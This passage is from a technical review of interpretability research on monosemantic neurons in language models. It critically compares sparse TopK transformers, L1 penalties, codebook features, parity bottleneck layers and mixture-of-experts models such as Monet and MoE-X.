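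Jermyn and colleagues also trained their networks on squared error, and clean and mixed solutions had nearly the same loss. According to Bricken and colleagues, later work on more realistic tasks suggested that this near-equality was specific to the task Jermyn and colleagues chose. Jermyn is one of the main authors of both papers, which gives the correction some weight, but Bricken and colleagues give no data for it.

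### Does this rule out monosemantic language models?

The example proves that sparse activity does not guarantee monosemantic neurons, because a network without superposition can still predict better with a neuron that responds to unrelated features. The one-hot experiments suggest that this also happens in trained language models, although nobody outside Anthropic can check how often.

Bricken and colleagues go further and conclude that they do not believe architectural changes can produce fully monosemantic language models. They compare representing more features in mixed neurons with representing fewer features in clean ones. This tradeoff arises only if the network has too few neurons, so their conclusion also requires that no practical layer is wide enough for the features it has to represent.

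Bricken and colleagues have some evidence for this premise. They decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 directions and kept finding new and rarer features in larger decompositions, so they suspected they hadn't found them all. But many of these features are finer versions of broader ones, as with the features for base64 text, and they acknowledge that there may be no correct number of features. If related features can share a neuron without making it polysemantic, the layer needs only enough neurons for the groups of related features, and nobody has counted those groups.

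The premise might not hold if a layer is wide enough. Korznikov and colleagues later tested this by training a language model with 8,192 neurons per layer, only eight of which could fire at a time.

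## How clean do neurons become when only a few may fire?

The neurons in Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model were much easier to describe than those of an ordinary model with the same loss. But the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to reach that loss, and the researchers did not look for mixed features outside the MLP layers.

### The Sparse Transformer

Each MLP layer in the *Sparse Transformer* computes

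MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

V_in and V_out are weight matrices. TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With K = 2, the activations (0.9, 0.2, 0, 0.7, 0.4) become (0.9, 0, 0, 0.7, 0). V_out contains one output vector per neuron, so the layer's output is a sum of at most K of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

Unlike SoLU, TopK removes small activations completely, so a later normalization cannot enlarge them.

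Korznikov and colleagues trained their models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each model has five layers, a residual stream of 256 numbers, and 256 × M neurons in each MLP layer. The researchers used seven values of M from 1 to 64 and five settings of K (8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit), which gave 35 models. They trained all of them with the same random seed on the same 4.9 billion tokens.

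A neuron that never reaches the top K gets no gradient, so training can't improve it. Every 1,000 steps, the researchers gave new random weights to neurons that fired on fewer than five in a million tokens. Even so, 22.9% of the neurons were dead in the widest model with K = 8. With M = 32 (8,192 neurons per layer) and K = 8, only 3.5% were dead, so they chose that model for closer study. Its average neuron fires on about 0.1% of tokens.

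### How much extra width makes up for sparsity?

The losses of the 35 models roughly follow the formula

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Each halving of K raises the loss by about 1%, and each doubling of the width lowers it by about 2.6%. If two models have the same loss, then

M₂/M₁ = (K₁/K₂)^(0.015/0.038)

Reducing K from 64 to 8 therefore requires about 2.3 times the width (8^0.39) to keep the loss the same. For example, the formula gives the same loss for 8,192 neurons with eight active as for about 3,600 with 64 active.

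This factor is imprecise. Using the ends of the confidence intervals for the two exponents gives values from 1.9 to 3.0. The formula also predicts a loss of 1.441 for the main model, whose measured loss was 1.466. That error of 0.025 is more than half the 0.044 difference in loss that the formula predicts between K = 8 and K = 64 at this width.

Removing the limit altogether, which makes the model *dense*, saves even more neurons. The dense model that matched the main model's loss had only 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many. The sparse layer also needs more computation, because it has to calculate all 8,192 activations before selecting the eight largest. Even if the hardware skipped the inactive neurons when calculating the output, the sparse layer would need about four times as many multiplications as the dense one.

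### Are the neurons monosemantic?

Korznikov and colleagues calculated AutoInterp scores for 100 random neurons from each of several models:

| Model | Neurons per layer | AutoInterp score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Sparse, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

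Given a description of a sparse neuron, GPT-4o-mini sorted about 17 of 20 examples correctly on average, compared with 12 for neurons in the dense model of equal loss. The two dense models' confidence intervals overlap, so width alone explains little of the gain. Limiting the number of active neurons raised the score by another 0.2.

Some of that increase may come from removing weak activations rather than from changing what the strong ones respond to. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested neurons in Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary language model, against the units of a *transcoder*. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input using a few active units at a time. On a test of how distinguishable each unit's activating texts are, the neurons did about as well as the transcoder's units when the examples came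 from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples covered the full range.

The AutoInterp test gives weak activations less weight but doesn't exclude them. A useful control would keep only the eight strongest activations per token in the wide dense model and score its neurons again. If their scores rose to about 0.87, training with TopK would not have made the strong activations cleaner.

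TopK would still have an advantage in that case, because later layers cannot use the activations that it removes. Ordinary models do rely on their weaker activations. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest activations in Gemma, the error in the layer's output was larger than the output's variance. They had to train a linear correction before the model's predictions came close to the originals.

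The Sparse Transformer also has some weak activations, because TopK has no fixed threshold and keeps the eight largest activations on each token, however small. Korznikov and colleagues examined 20 random neurons at several activation levels and concluded that each responds to a specific concept. For example, one neuron fires on "lesson" when a story states its moral. At a tenth of its maximum activation, it still fires on closely related phrases such as "learned that".

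Another neuron is less consistent. It fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprising sight, as in "something they had never seen before: a dead bird". The published examples at a tenth of its maximum activation include "heard that", "It was foolish" and "didn't like it", which have no obvious connection to surprises. If they are unrelated, this neuron isn't monosemantic over its whole range, even though its strong activations fit one description.

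The researchers scored only one sparse model, so it is unclear how quickly neurons become mixed as K increases. Every model used the same seed, so the confidence intervals reflect the choice of 100 neurons, not differences between training runs. TinyStories has simple language and a limited range of subjects. Korznikov and colleagues say their models are too small to represent features for abstract reasoning or world knowledge.

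The Sparse Transformer can also be used to test methods that decompose a network after training. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on the third MLP layer, giving each the same number of units and the same K as the layer. They then compared each neuron's output vector with the closest direction each method learned. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.465 for the autoencoder and 0.709 for the transcoder. An autoencoder can therefore fail to recover a network's own neurons even when a sparse solution exists and the autoencoder has the right number of directions.

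### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

If neurons have clear meanings, a small set of them might be enough to explain a prediction. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", for which the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. They ranked neurons by their effect on that probability and searched for a small circuit. To measure its *faithfulness*, they set all other MLP neurons to zero and divided the remaining probability of "eat" by the original probability. To measure its *completeness*, they removed only the circuit and calculated the same ratio, so a lower value is better.

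A circuit of 11 neurons had a faithfulness of about 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2. Some of its neurons respond to words in the prompt, others represent hunger or a named character, and the rest make verbs such as "eat" more likely. Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. Removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect.

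The researchers repeated the search for 15 other prompts. In 15 of the 16 cases, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.95, and the median was 12. But neurons outside a faithful circuit may also be able to produce the answer. For example, three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", yet removing them left 90% of the word's probability.

The small circuits are partly a consequence of TopK, because at most 40 neurons across the five layers can fire on any one token. The model also gave its predicted next word a probability of at least 80% in every prompt, and the attention layers remained intact. Korznikov and colleagues did not search for circuits in their dense models, so the median of 12 doesn't show how much TopK helped. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether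 an ordinary language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. The tasks and measures differ, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show which model is easier to understand.

### Compressing clean neurons into mixed ones

Korznikov and colleagues then used the sparse model to study how mixing arises. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons (the *student*) to imitate the third MLP layer, which has 8,192 sparse neurons (the *teacher*). The student's normalized squared error was 7.8%.

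To measure how the student represents one teacher neuron, they averaged each student neuron's activation over all inputs on which the teacher neuron fires, then divided these averages by their total. About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of a typical teacher neuron's total. In the other direction, about 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80% of a typical student neuron's total.

One student neuron, for example, combined four teacher neurons with different functions. The teacher neurons fire on "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and are associated with body parts, verbs, words such as "again", and expressions of time.

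The number 150 largely follows from the difference in size between the teacher and the student. If each of the 8,192 teacher neurons is linked to 20 student neurons, the 1,024 student neurons have an average of 160 links each. The figure of about 20 student neurons per teacher neuron is more informative, because it is far lower than in a random baseline.

The method can also make student neurons look more mixed than they are. Suppose two teacher neurons always fire together and two student neurons each copy a different one. Whenever the first teacher neuron fires, both student neurons are active, so the method links that teacher neuron to both. This could also explain why teacher neurons that often fire together appeared to share more student neurons. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, by contrast, features that occurred together tended to be at right angles to each other.

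The researchers also tested this more directly by comparing weights. For each student neuron, they averaged the teacher neurons' weight vectors, counting the most strongly linked neurons more heavily. The average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the student neuron's own weights, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the links. The student neurons therefore seem to combine the weights of several teacher neurons.

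The experiment shows that compressing a sparse layer trained on real text into fewer neurons can turn largely clean neurons into mixed ones. The student learned only to copy another layer, not to predict text, so the experiment does not show that compression is why ordinary models have mixed neurons. It's also unclear whether the student's features are in superposition as Shi and colleagues define it, because nobody tested whether a decoder could recover the 8,192 original activations from the student's 1,024.

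The wide dense model's score suggests that a shortage of neurons isn't the only cause of mixing. The model has as many neurons as the sparse model and was trained on the same stories, but it scored only 0.667. Either it represents many more features than the sparse model, or it mixes features that it has room to separate. Training a dense student with 8,192 neurons would help distinguish these explanations. If the student's neurons were mixed too, compression could not be the reason.

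### Does this answer Anthropic's objection?

According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Bricken and colleagues object that purely monosemantic models are infeasible because their loss would be too high. The Sparse Transformer is good evidence against a broad version of this claim. Its neurons are far easier to describe than a dense model's, and it has the same loss as a dense model with fewer neurons.

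It does not refute the claim about *fully* monosemantic models. The neuron for surprising sights seems to activate weakly on unrelated text, and the average score is consistent with other neurons being mixed too. Some of the remaining errors may come from poor descriptions, but the test cannot distinguish these from errors caused by mixing.

The result also fits the theory behind the objection, in which mixing features in a neuron lowers the loss only if neurons are scarce. A total of 8,192 neurons, with eight allowed to fire at once, may be enough for most of the features that help predict children's stories. A model trained on varied text would need many more, though nobody knows how many.

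The 35 released models would allow a more direct test. If a shortage of neurons causes mixing, AutoInterp scores at K = 8 should rise as the layers widen from 256 to 8,192 neurons. If sparsity alone makes neurons clean, even the narrow models should score well.

Even if every MLP neuron were clean, each layer's 8,192 output vectors would still share a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so many would have to overlap. Korznikov and colleagues did not measure whether this overlap causes mixing elsewhere or whether the sparse model has more overlap than a dense one.

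### L1 penalties in large models

An L1 penalty discourages activity without fixing how many neurons may fire. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained language models with such a penalty in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*. They report that a mild penalty leaves more than 99% of activations at zero, with a negligible effect on performance in later tests. Their models had up to billions of parameters, far larger than the Sparse Transformer.

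The sparse models were designed for speed, not interpretability. With software that skips the zeros, they ran up to 20.5% faster and trained up to 21.9% faster. Sparsity at this level is weak evidence about whether the neurons are clean, especially since L1 penalties reduced mixing in one of the toy networks described earlier and helped cause it in another.

The number of active neurons also varies widely between tokens, and the maximum is often orders of magnitude above the average. On tokens with many active neurons, the network could still spread features across them. TopK prevents this by applying the same limit to every token.

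The neurons in Cetin and colleagues' main models can also carry two features by using opposite signs. Like most recent language models, these models have *gated* MLP layers, which compute each neuron's activation as a product:

h = (xW_u) · ReLU(xW_g)

Here W_u and W_g are two sets of weights. The second factor can't be negative, but the first can, so the neuron's activation can be positive or negative. In Lecomte and colleagues' toy network, pairs of features shared a neuron by using opposite signs, and the L1 penalty treats both signs alike. Shabalin and Piotrowski analyze each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign.

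### Codebook features

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) also removes differences in activation strength. It adds a *codebook*, a list of learned vectors called codes, to an existing model. At each step, the model compares an activation vector with all the codes and replaces it with the sum of the k most similar ones. A code is either on or off, so it cannot carry additional features at low activation.

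The researchers place codebooks on the outputs of attention heads or MLP layers and continue training the whole model. The loss combines the usual prediction error with a term that keeps the chosen codes close to the original activations.

They first tested the method on an artificial language of two-digit numbers, in which each of the 100 possible numbers can be followed by ten others. In one model, each codebook had 10,000 codes, only one of which could be active at a time. Some codes in the later MLP layers responded to particular numbers. When such a code fired, its number was present 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron when its threshold was set to detect the same share of cases. Replacing the codes in the MLP layers with those for another number changed the model's predictions almost entirely to the ones for that other number.

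This suggests that one-hot activations can be clean when there are far more units than features. But limiting the model to one code made it worse at the task. Only 64% of the steps it generated were valid, compared with 97% for the original model. With 128 active codes from codebooks of 20,000, 96% were valid.

In language models, the cost depended strongly on how many codes could be active. The table shows losses on Wikipedia articles:

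| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebooks | 2.41 |
| 160 million parameters, no codebooks | 2.72 |
| 410 million, attention codebooks, k = 8 | 2.74 |
| 410 million, attention codebooks, k = 64 | 2.55 |
| 410 million, MLP codebooks, k = 100 | 3.03 |
| 410 million, MLP codebooks in 16 groups, k = 64 each | 2.57 |

With eight active codes per attention head, the larger model did about as well as an ordinary model less than half its size. But a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, with 100 active codes after its MLP layer, had a loss of 1.57, the same as without a codebook.

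Tamkin and colleagues also compared codes with neurons on simple text patterns, such as years that begin with 2. The codes' precision was on average over 30% higher than the neurons'. This comparison favors the codes, because the researchers picked codes that seemed to have a simple meaning, then searched for neurons that matched the same patterns. The codes also affect what the model writes. Activating codes related to football raised the share of generated texts that mention football from 7.5% to 95%.

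The neurons inside the MLP layers can still mix features, because the codebook comes after them. The method therefore produces cleaner units at certain points in the network, but doesn't make the network's own neurons monosemantic.

### Parity bottleneck layers

A large codebook uses a lot of memory, and comparing every activation vector with every code is slow. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, calculate the codes from a fixed rule instead of storing them. Before each MLP layer, they place a *parity bottleneck* that replaces the layer's input with a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary.

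Each direction has a number, written in binary. All its coordinates have the same size, and each coordinate's sign is set by a certain selection of the binary digits. The coordinate is negative if those digits contain an odd number of 1s and positive if they contain an even number. For direction 101, a coordinate that uses the first two digits is negative because they contain one 1, while a coordinate that uses the first and third digits is positive because they contain two. Mack and colleagues choose the selections so that all directions are nearly at right angles to each other. With 2,048 dimensions, no two directions have a dot product above about 0.045.

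The directions have no meaning at first. The researchers hypothesize that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will acquire interpretable features if the model can use only a few at a time. Their main models first select 16 of the input's coordinates. They then search a limited set of directions linked to those coordinates and select 32 of roughly 32,000, which gives 48 active directions per token.

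Mack and colleagues trained bottleneck models with 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of web text. The larger one reached a loss of 2.808. A dense model of the same size reached 2.828 with only 3 billion tokens, so the bottleneck model needed 6.7 times as much text to reach a similar loss. It also took 1.22 times as long per token, so training took about 8 times as long overall. For the smaller model, training took about 14 times as long by the same calculation.

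On a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, the bottleneck's directions scored 0.80 for automated interpretability, below the 0.86 and 0.89 of two kinds of autoencoder trained on a dense model. But they were slightly better at detecting known properties of the text, scoring 0.802 against the autoencoders' 0.786 and 0.769. Changing a model's answer in three well-studied tasks also took fewer edits to the bottleneck's directions than to the autoencoders'. The interpretability scores are not comparable with the Sparse Transformer's 0.866, because the tests and training texts differ.

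The bottleneck selects directions by absolute value, so each one can be active with either sign. Mack and colleagues found that positive and negative activations of the same direction usually had unrelated meanings, so they count each direction as two features before scoring it. This makes the features easier to interpret, but most of these directions are still polysemantic by the definition used for neurons.

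The MLP layer's only input comes from the bottleneck, so the layer can use only what the 48 active directions carry. Its neurons can still mix features, though, and the attention layers still read the residual stream directly. In early experiments, adding a bottleneck before the attention layers gave a similar loss but made the features harder to interpret, so the researchers left it out.

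## Do mixtures of many small experts separate concepts?

The Sparse Transformer computes all 8,192 activations in a layer, then discards all but eight. A *mixture of experts* instead divides the layer into smaller MLPs, called experts, and chooses a few of them for each token before computing any activations. Developers adopted this design to save computation. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) note that the ten highest-ranked models with a disclosed architecture all used it at the time of writing. If routing also separates concepts, many models already in use would be easier to interpret than dense ones, without any special training.

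### How routing works

A small matrix, the *router*, gives each expert a score for the current token. The layer keeps the k highest scores and turns them into weights that add up to 1. It then runs only those k experts and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight. For example, if four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 and k is 2, the first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) show in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* that such a layer is equivalent to one wide, sparse MLP. Multiplying each expert's activations by its routing weight and joining the results gives the activations of the wide MLP. With M experts of D neurons each, it has MD neurons, and those of unselected experts are zero. The router therefore selects neurons in blocks of D, whereas TopK selects them one by one.

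Using many small experts could reduce mixing in two ways. The layer has more neurons for the same computation per token, so features have more room. The router can also send different kinds of input, such as Korean text and HTTP requests, to different experts, and features cannot interfere within a layer if their experts are never active together. But each expert still has to represent everything that matters in the tokens it receives. If it has too few neurons for that, it may mix features for the same reason a dense layer does.

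### Less superposition in a toy model

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) adds routing to the toy network that compresses and reconstructs a list of features. Each expert has its own compression matrix and hidden vector. The router reads the list of features and picks k experts, and the output is the weighted sum of their reconstructions.

With 20 features of decreasing importance, a dense network with six hidden dimensions represented 10 features, while a network with three experts of two dimensions each, only one active at a time, represented 8. Some features still overlapped within an expert, but none interfered with features in other experts.

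The researchers then used 100 features and divided 20 hidden dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network represented the most features per dimension. The mixtures represented fewer as the number of experts rose, and tended to stop at about one per dimension, where features no longer need to overlap. However, the dense network's loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, a gap that narrowed with more experts. Some of the superposition therefore disappeared because the mixtures represented fewer features, not because they separated them.

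Part of the trend may also come from the measure, which weights each expert's features per dimension, adds up the results and divides by k. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the weight both as the probability that the network uses an expert and as the expert's average routing weight. Dividing by k gives an average if the weights are probabilities, which add up to k, but makes the result k times too small if they are routing weights, which add up to 1. That error would grow with the number of experts, because k rose with it, from 1 to 2 to 5. The network with four experts had a k of 1, so its lower superposition doesn't depend on which description is correct.

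In smaller networks with two or three features, the abrupt switches that Elhage and colleagues had seen in dense networks became more gradual when the network had several experts. One expert usually specialized in the most important feature.

Developers often judge a mixture by whether it distributes tokens evenly among its experts. Chaudhari and colleagues propose defining an expert's specialization by the features it represents monosemantically. They report that experts organize around coherent combinations of features "when initialized appropriately". The starting weights therefore matter, as they did in Jermyn and colleagues' networks.

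Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean that features overlap less, and they say they do not test whether features align with neurons. Their router also has an easier task than a language model's, because it reads the complete list of features before any compression. A language model's router reads the residual stream, where features may already overlap.

### Monet: 262,144 experts from 1,024 halves

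An expert that handles a large share of all text can hardly have a single narrow meaning. Park, Ahn and colleagues therefore increased the number of experts to 262,144 per layer in *Monet* (2025, first released in December 2024).

Storing that many separate experts would take too much memory. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, an expert has 16 neurons and the residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so each expert needs about 65,000 weights. All of them together would need 17 billion weights in every layer. Monet instead stores 512 bottom halves, which compute activations, and 512 top halves, which turn activations back into a vector. Any bottom half can work with any top half:

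Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

Here Uᵢ and bᵢ belong to bottom half i, and Vⱼ and cⱼ to top half j. There are 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs, but the halves contain only about 34 million weights. The number of weights grows with the square root of the number of experts, so four times as many experts need twice as many weights. A second version splits each expert into a left and a right half, each with half of the neurons. It did better than the first version on benchmarks. The 1.4-billion-parameter model averaged 47.8% on eight of them, compared with 48.4% for a dense model of similar size.

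The router scores bottom halves and top halves separately and multiplies the scores. If one routing head selects bottom halves 1 and 2 and top halves 1 and 2, all four combinations become active, so the head cannot activate only (1, 1) and (2, 2).

The experts also share neurons. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the halves contain 8,192 neurons per layer, four times the width of the residual stream, which is a common ratio in dense transformers. Each neuron belongs to 512 experts. Even if every expert had one meaning, a neuron would be very unlikely to be monosemantic unless the 512 experts that share it had related meanings.

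Park and colleagues show examples of experts that each appear to respond to a single concept. One has its highest routing scores on the names of U.S. states. Two others respond to the token "Bay", one in "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian". These examples show only the highest scores of selected experts, so they provide little evidence about typical experts or weak activations. Even among the highest scores, an expert labelled "chemical compounds" responds to "Formula F1" as well as to "SO2". Park and colleagues say that their automated descriptions still need to be tested quantitatively.

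Their main quantitative evidence comes from removing experts. They sorted questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, into 14 subjects. They assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as in any other subject, then removed all the experts for one subject at a time. For comparison, they suppressed subject-specific neurons in a dense model. They also removed experts for one of six programming languages from a version of Monet trained on code. Averaging their published results gives these changes in percentage points:

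| Removed | Change in the targeted area | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Monet's experts for one subject | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| A dense model's neurons for one subject | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| Monet's experts for one programming language | −19.6 | −1.3 |

The damage in Monet was much more selective, especially for programming languages. With its Python experts removed, the model wrote code resembling C when asked for a Python function. In another test, Park and colleagues removed the 4.1% of experts whose activity correlated most strongly with toxic text. On prompts likely to cause toxic text, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 93% to 77%, and average performance on other tasks didn't change.

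The comparison with the dense model isn't quite fair, because the researchers suppressed an average of 6% of its neurons for each subject but removed only 2.2% of Monet's experts. A larger cut would probably do more damage on other subjects. Some subjects also had few questions. Engineering had 145, so its 4.1-point drop amounts to six answers.

Much of the knowledge also remained. Monet answered about 35% of the MMLU questions correctly, and guessing gives 25%, so an average loss of 2.7 points removes only about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. The remaining advantage may depend on experts that didn't meet the criterion, on the attention layers, or on skills that every subject needs. By Park and colleagues' counts, about two thirds of the experts didn't belong to any subject. These experts may still be monosemantic, since an expert that handles only quotation marks, for example,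 would be useful in every subject.

Selective removal also doesn't require monosemantic experts. An expert that mixed the French Revolution with Roman roads would count as a history expert, and removing it would leave chemistry intact. The tests show that Monet keeps broad subjects fairly separate, which may be enough for removing knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts so that it can be removed with them.

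### MoE-X: choosing the sparsest experts

Yang and colleagues aimed for monosemantic neurons inside the experts. They worked mostly with chess, where one can list many of the relevant features in advance. Their models learned to predict the next character in games written as text. The team then looked for neurons that indicate whether a particular kind of piece stands on a particular square. With 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, there are 768 such properties.

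They used two scores, both between 0 and 1. *Coverage* is the F1 score of the best neuron for each property, averaged over all properties. *Reconstruction* measures how well the whole board can be recovered using only neurons that detect a property with at least 95% precision.

In preliminary experiments, wider layers scored better and sparser activations usually helped, though the sparsest were not always best. Yang and colleagues built both properties into a mixture called MoE-X, which has eight experts of 2,048 neurons each, two of which are active for each token. The experts use ReLU, so many activations are exactly zero. The router favors the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons.

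Counting the active neurons exactly would require running every expert, so the router estimates the count. It treats the inputs to an expert's neurons as if they followed a bell curve, and calculates the mean μ and spread s from the expert's weights and the token's vector. The expected share of active neurons is Φ(μ/s), the proportion of a standard bell curve below μ/s. A lower share gives a higher routing score. For example, an expert with μ = −1 and s = 1 should have about 16% of its 2,048 neurons active, or 325, while an expert with μ = 0 should have 1,024. If these two have the highest scores, they get routing weights of 0.66 and 0.34.

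On its own, this rule would favor experts whose neurons stay inactive on the token. The prediction loss counteracts this, because such experts contribute nothing to the output. The rule also affects training, since an expert gains routing weight when changes to its weights make it sparser.

The chess models had nearly equal losses, but their scores differed:

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
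|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet (bottom and top halves) | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture, 2 of 8 experts active | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Most of the gain in coverage came from routing itself, since the ordinary mixture scored almost as well as MoE-X. Reconstruction improved further, mainly because of ReLU, which raised the ordinary mixture's score to 0.829. The new router added only another 0.011, but it reduced the average number of active neurons from 313 to 166.

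The result also depends heavily on how training started. Yang and colleagues copied the weights of a trained dense model into the experts and continued training from there. When they trained MoE-X from random weights, it reached a reconstruction score of only 0.657, below the 0.674 that the dense model reached with the same additional training. They explain that each expert receives only a quarter of the tokens and therefore learns more slowly. This is plausible, but the architecture alone still didn't produce the high score.

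Coverage favors models with many neurons because it uses only the best neuron for each property. MoE-X has 16,384 neurons, compared with 4,096 in the dense model. The other neurons could all be polysemantic without lowering the score.

Monet's low score is more surprising, since its developers present it as a mixture of monosemantic experts. Yang and colleagues suspect that the linked routing scores prevent its experts from working independently. The score may also be low because they measured hidden activations multiplied by routing weights, whereas Park and colleagues' claims concern whole experts. Each of Monet's neurons serves 512 experts, so a neuron could respond to several concepts even if each expert handles only one. If Monet started from random weights, it also lacked MoE-X's head start.

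The researchers also trained MoE-X on web text. The small version had a perplexity of 19.4 on one test set, better than the 22.8 of a dense GPT-2 model but worse than the 18.4 of an ordinary mixture. They then had a language model describe 1,000 random neurons and tested the descriptions on texts from every tenth of each neuron's activation range, so that the test covered weak activations as well as strong ones. Descriptions of the small model's neurons did about as well as descriptions of the directions of a sparse autoencoder trained on the small GPT-2, and those for a medium-sized MoE-X did better. But the medium MoE-X is much larger than the small GPT-2, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

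### Neurons in ordinary mixtures

Most mixtures of experts were designed for speed, not interpretability. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested whether neurons in mixtures of experts are closer to monosemantic than those in dense models. The study examined 12 models and 58 properties of text, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each property, the researchers trained probes on between 1 and 64 neurons. If a single neuron is enough to detect a property, adding more should hardly improve the probe.

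In the mixtures, probes on one neuron often did nearly as well as probes on more neurons, but in dense models they did much worse. The difference remained when Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE, a mixture with 7 billion parameters of which about 1 billion are active per token, with the dense OLMo-7B. Total parameter count therefore can't explain it, although the two models also had different training data. Mixtures that activate a smaller share of their experts had cleaner neurons. Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts, scored noticeably lower than a Qwen3 model that activates about 6%.

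The probes for a mixture used only tokens that the router had sent to the neuron's expert. This makes sense for studying what the neuron does, because it never processes the other tokens. But part of the separation then comes from the router. A neuron may detect LaTeX perfectly among the tokens it receives and still miss most LaTeX, because the router sends most of it to other experts.

The filtering can also raise the score even when no neuron is clean. Herbst and colleagues collected equal numbers of tokens with and without each property, but the router may not preserve this balance. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert have the property, a probe that always predicts the property has an F1 score of about 0.95. Unless they balanced the tokens again, a high score may partly measure how selectively the router sends tokens to an expert. They also reported the best expert in the best layer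 for each property, which gave the mixtures more chances to score well. Finding one good neuron per property also doesn't show that the remaining neurons are clean.

The same neurons could be tested on an unfiltered sample, with their activation set to zero wherever the router doesn't choose their expert. This would count every missed token, and a probe that always answers yes would score only 0.67 because half of the tokens lack the property.

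### Experts and paths

Ye and colleagues studied which experts tokens pass through, rather than the neurons inside those experts. They examined six mixtures with 7 to 106 billion parameters and 32 to 128 experts per layer. They conclude that single experts are polysemantic, but that a sequence of experts across several layers has one meaning.

Their method relies on the router being linear. A router with 32 experts calculates 32 dot products with the token's vector, so it can respond to at most 32 directions. The researchers split the vector into a part along these directions, called *router-visible*, and a perpendicular remainder, called *router-blind*. If a router responded only to the first of three coordinates, the vector (2, 5, 1) would split into (2, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 1). Changing the blind part cannot change which expert that router selects.

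Probes trained on the visible part predicted the current layer's highest-scoring expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. Probes trained on the blind part predicted the next layer's expert 65 to 75% of the time. Each router therefore uses different information from the one before it. Ye and colleagues infer that each layer's experts help prepare the information that the next router uses. In every layer, information about the text's language and the token's identity and position was mostly in the blind part, and the difference between the two parts was largest in the middle layers.

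They recorded the highest-scoring expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text. Tokens with the same sequence of experts, or *path*, often had related meanings. One path contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and blood fats in three languages. In a different model, colons took different paths in Python code, in times of day and before lists or explanations.

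Paths divide text much more finely than experts do. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow 32⁹ (about 35 trillion) possible paths, which is over three million for each token in the sample. Tokens with very similar vectors will tend to take the same path, so we should expect coherent groups whether or not the router singles out meaningful features.

Ye and colleagues' control supports this. They sorted the vectors in each layer into 32 clusters and grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters in all nine layers. At least 95% of the sampled groups passed an automated interpretability test, whether the clustering used the visible part, the blind part or the whole vector. Ten tokens from a group included on average 4.3 different tokens for the visible part, 1.4 for the whole vector and 1.1 for the blind part. The visible part therefore groups different words by what they do in the text, while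 the blind part mostly groups repetitions of one word. This is evidence that routing reflects function, but not that paths are cleaner than other equally fine-grained groups.

A path also describes a whole token, which can have several features. A word may be in French, about cooking and part of a list, but it has only one path through the highest-scoring experts. To reflect all three properties, that path has to represent their combination, as in a local code.

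### Do the two studies conflict?

The findings about neurons and paths are compatible. Suppose an expert has one neuron for Korean text and another for HTTP requests. Each neuron is monosemantic, but the expert is selected for both kinds of text, so we can't tell from its selection alone which kind is present. We may be able to tell from its place in a longer path.

The studies do disagree about whole experts. Herbst and colleagues describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, and consider them interpretable units. Ye and colleagues call experts polysemantic but rely mainly on earlier studies, which found varied and often weak links between experts and categories such as subject or part of speech. Neither description follows from the other study's measurements.

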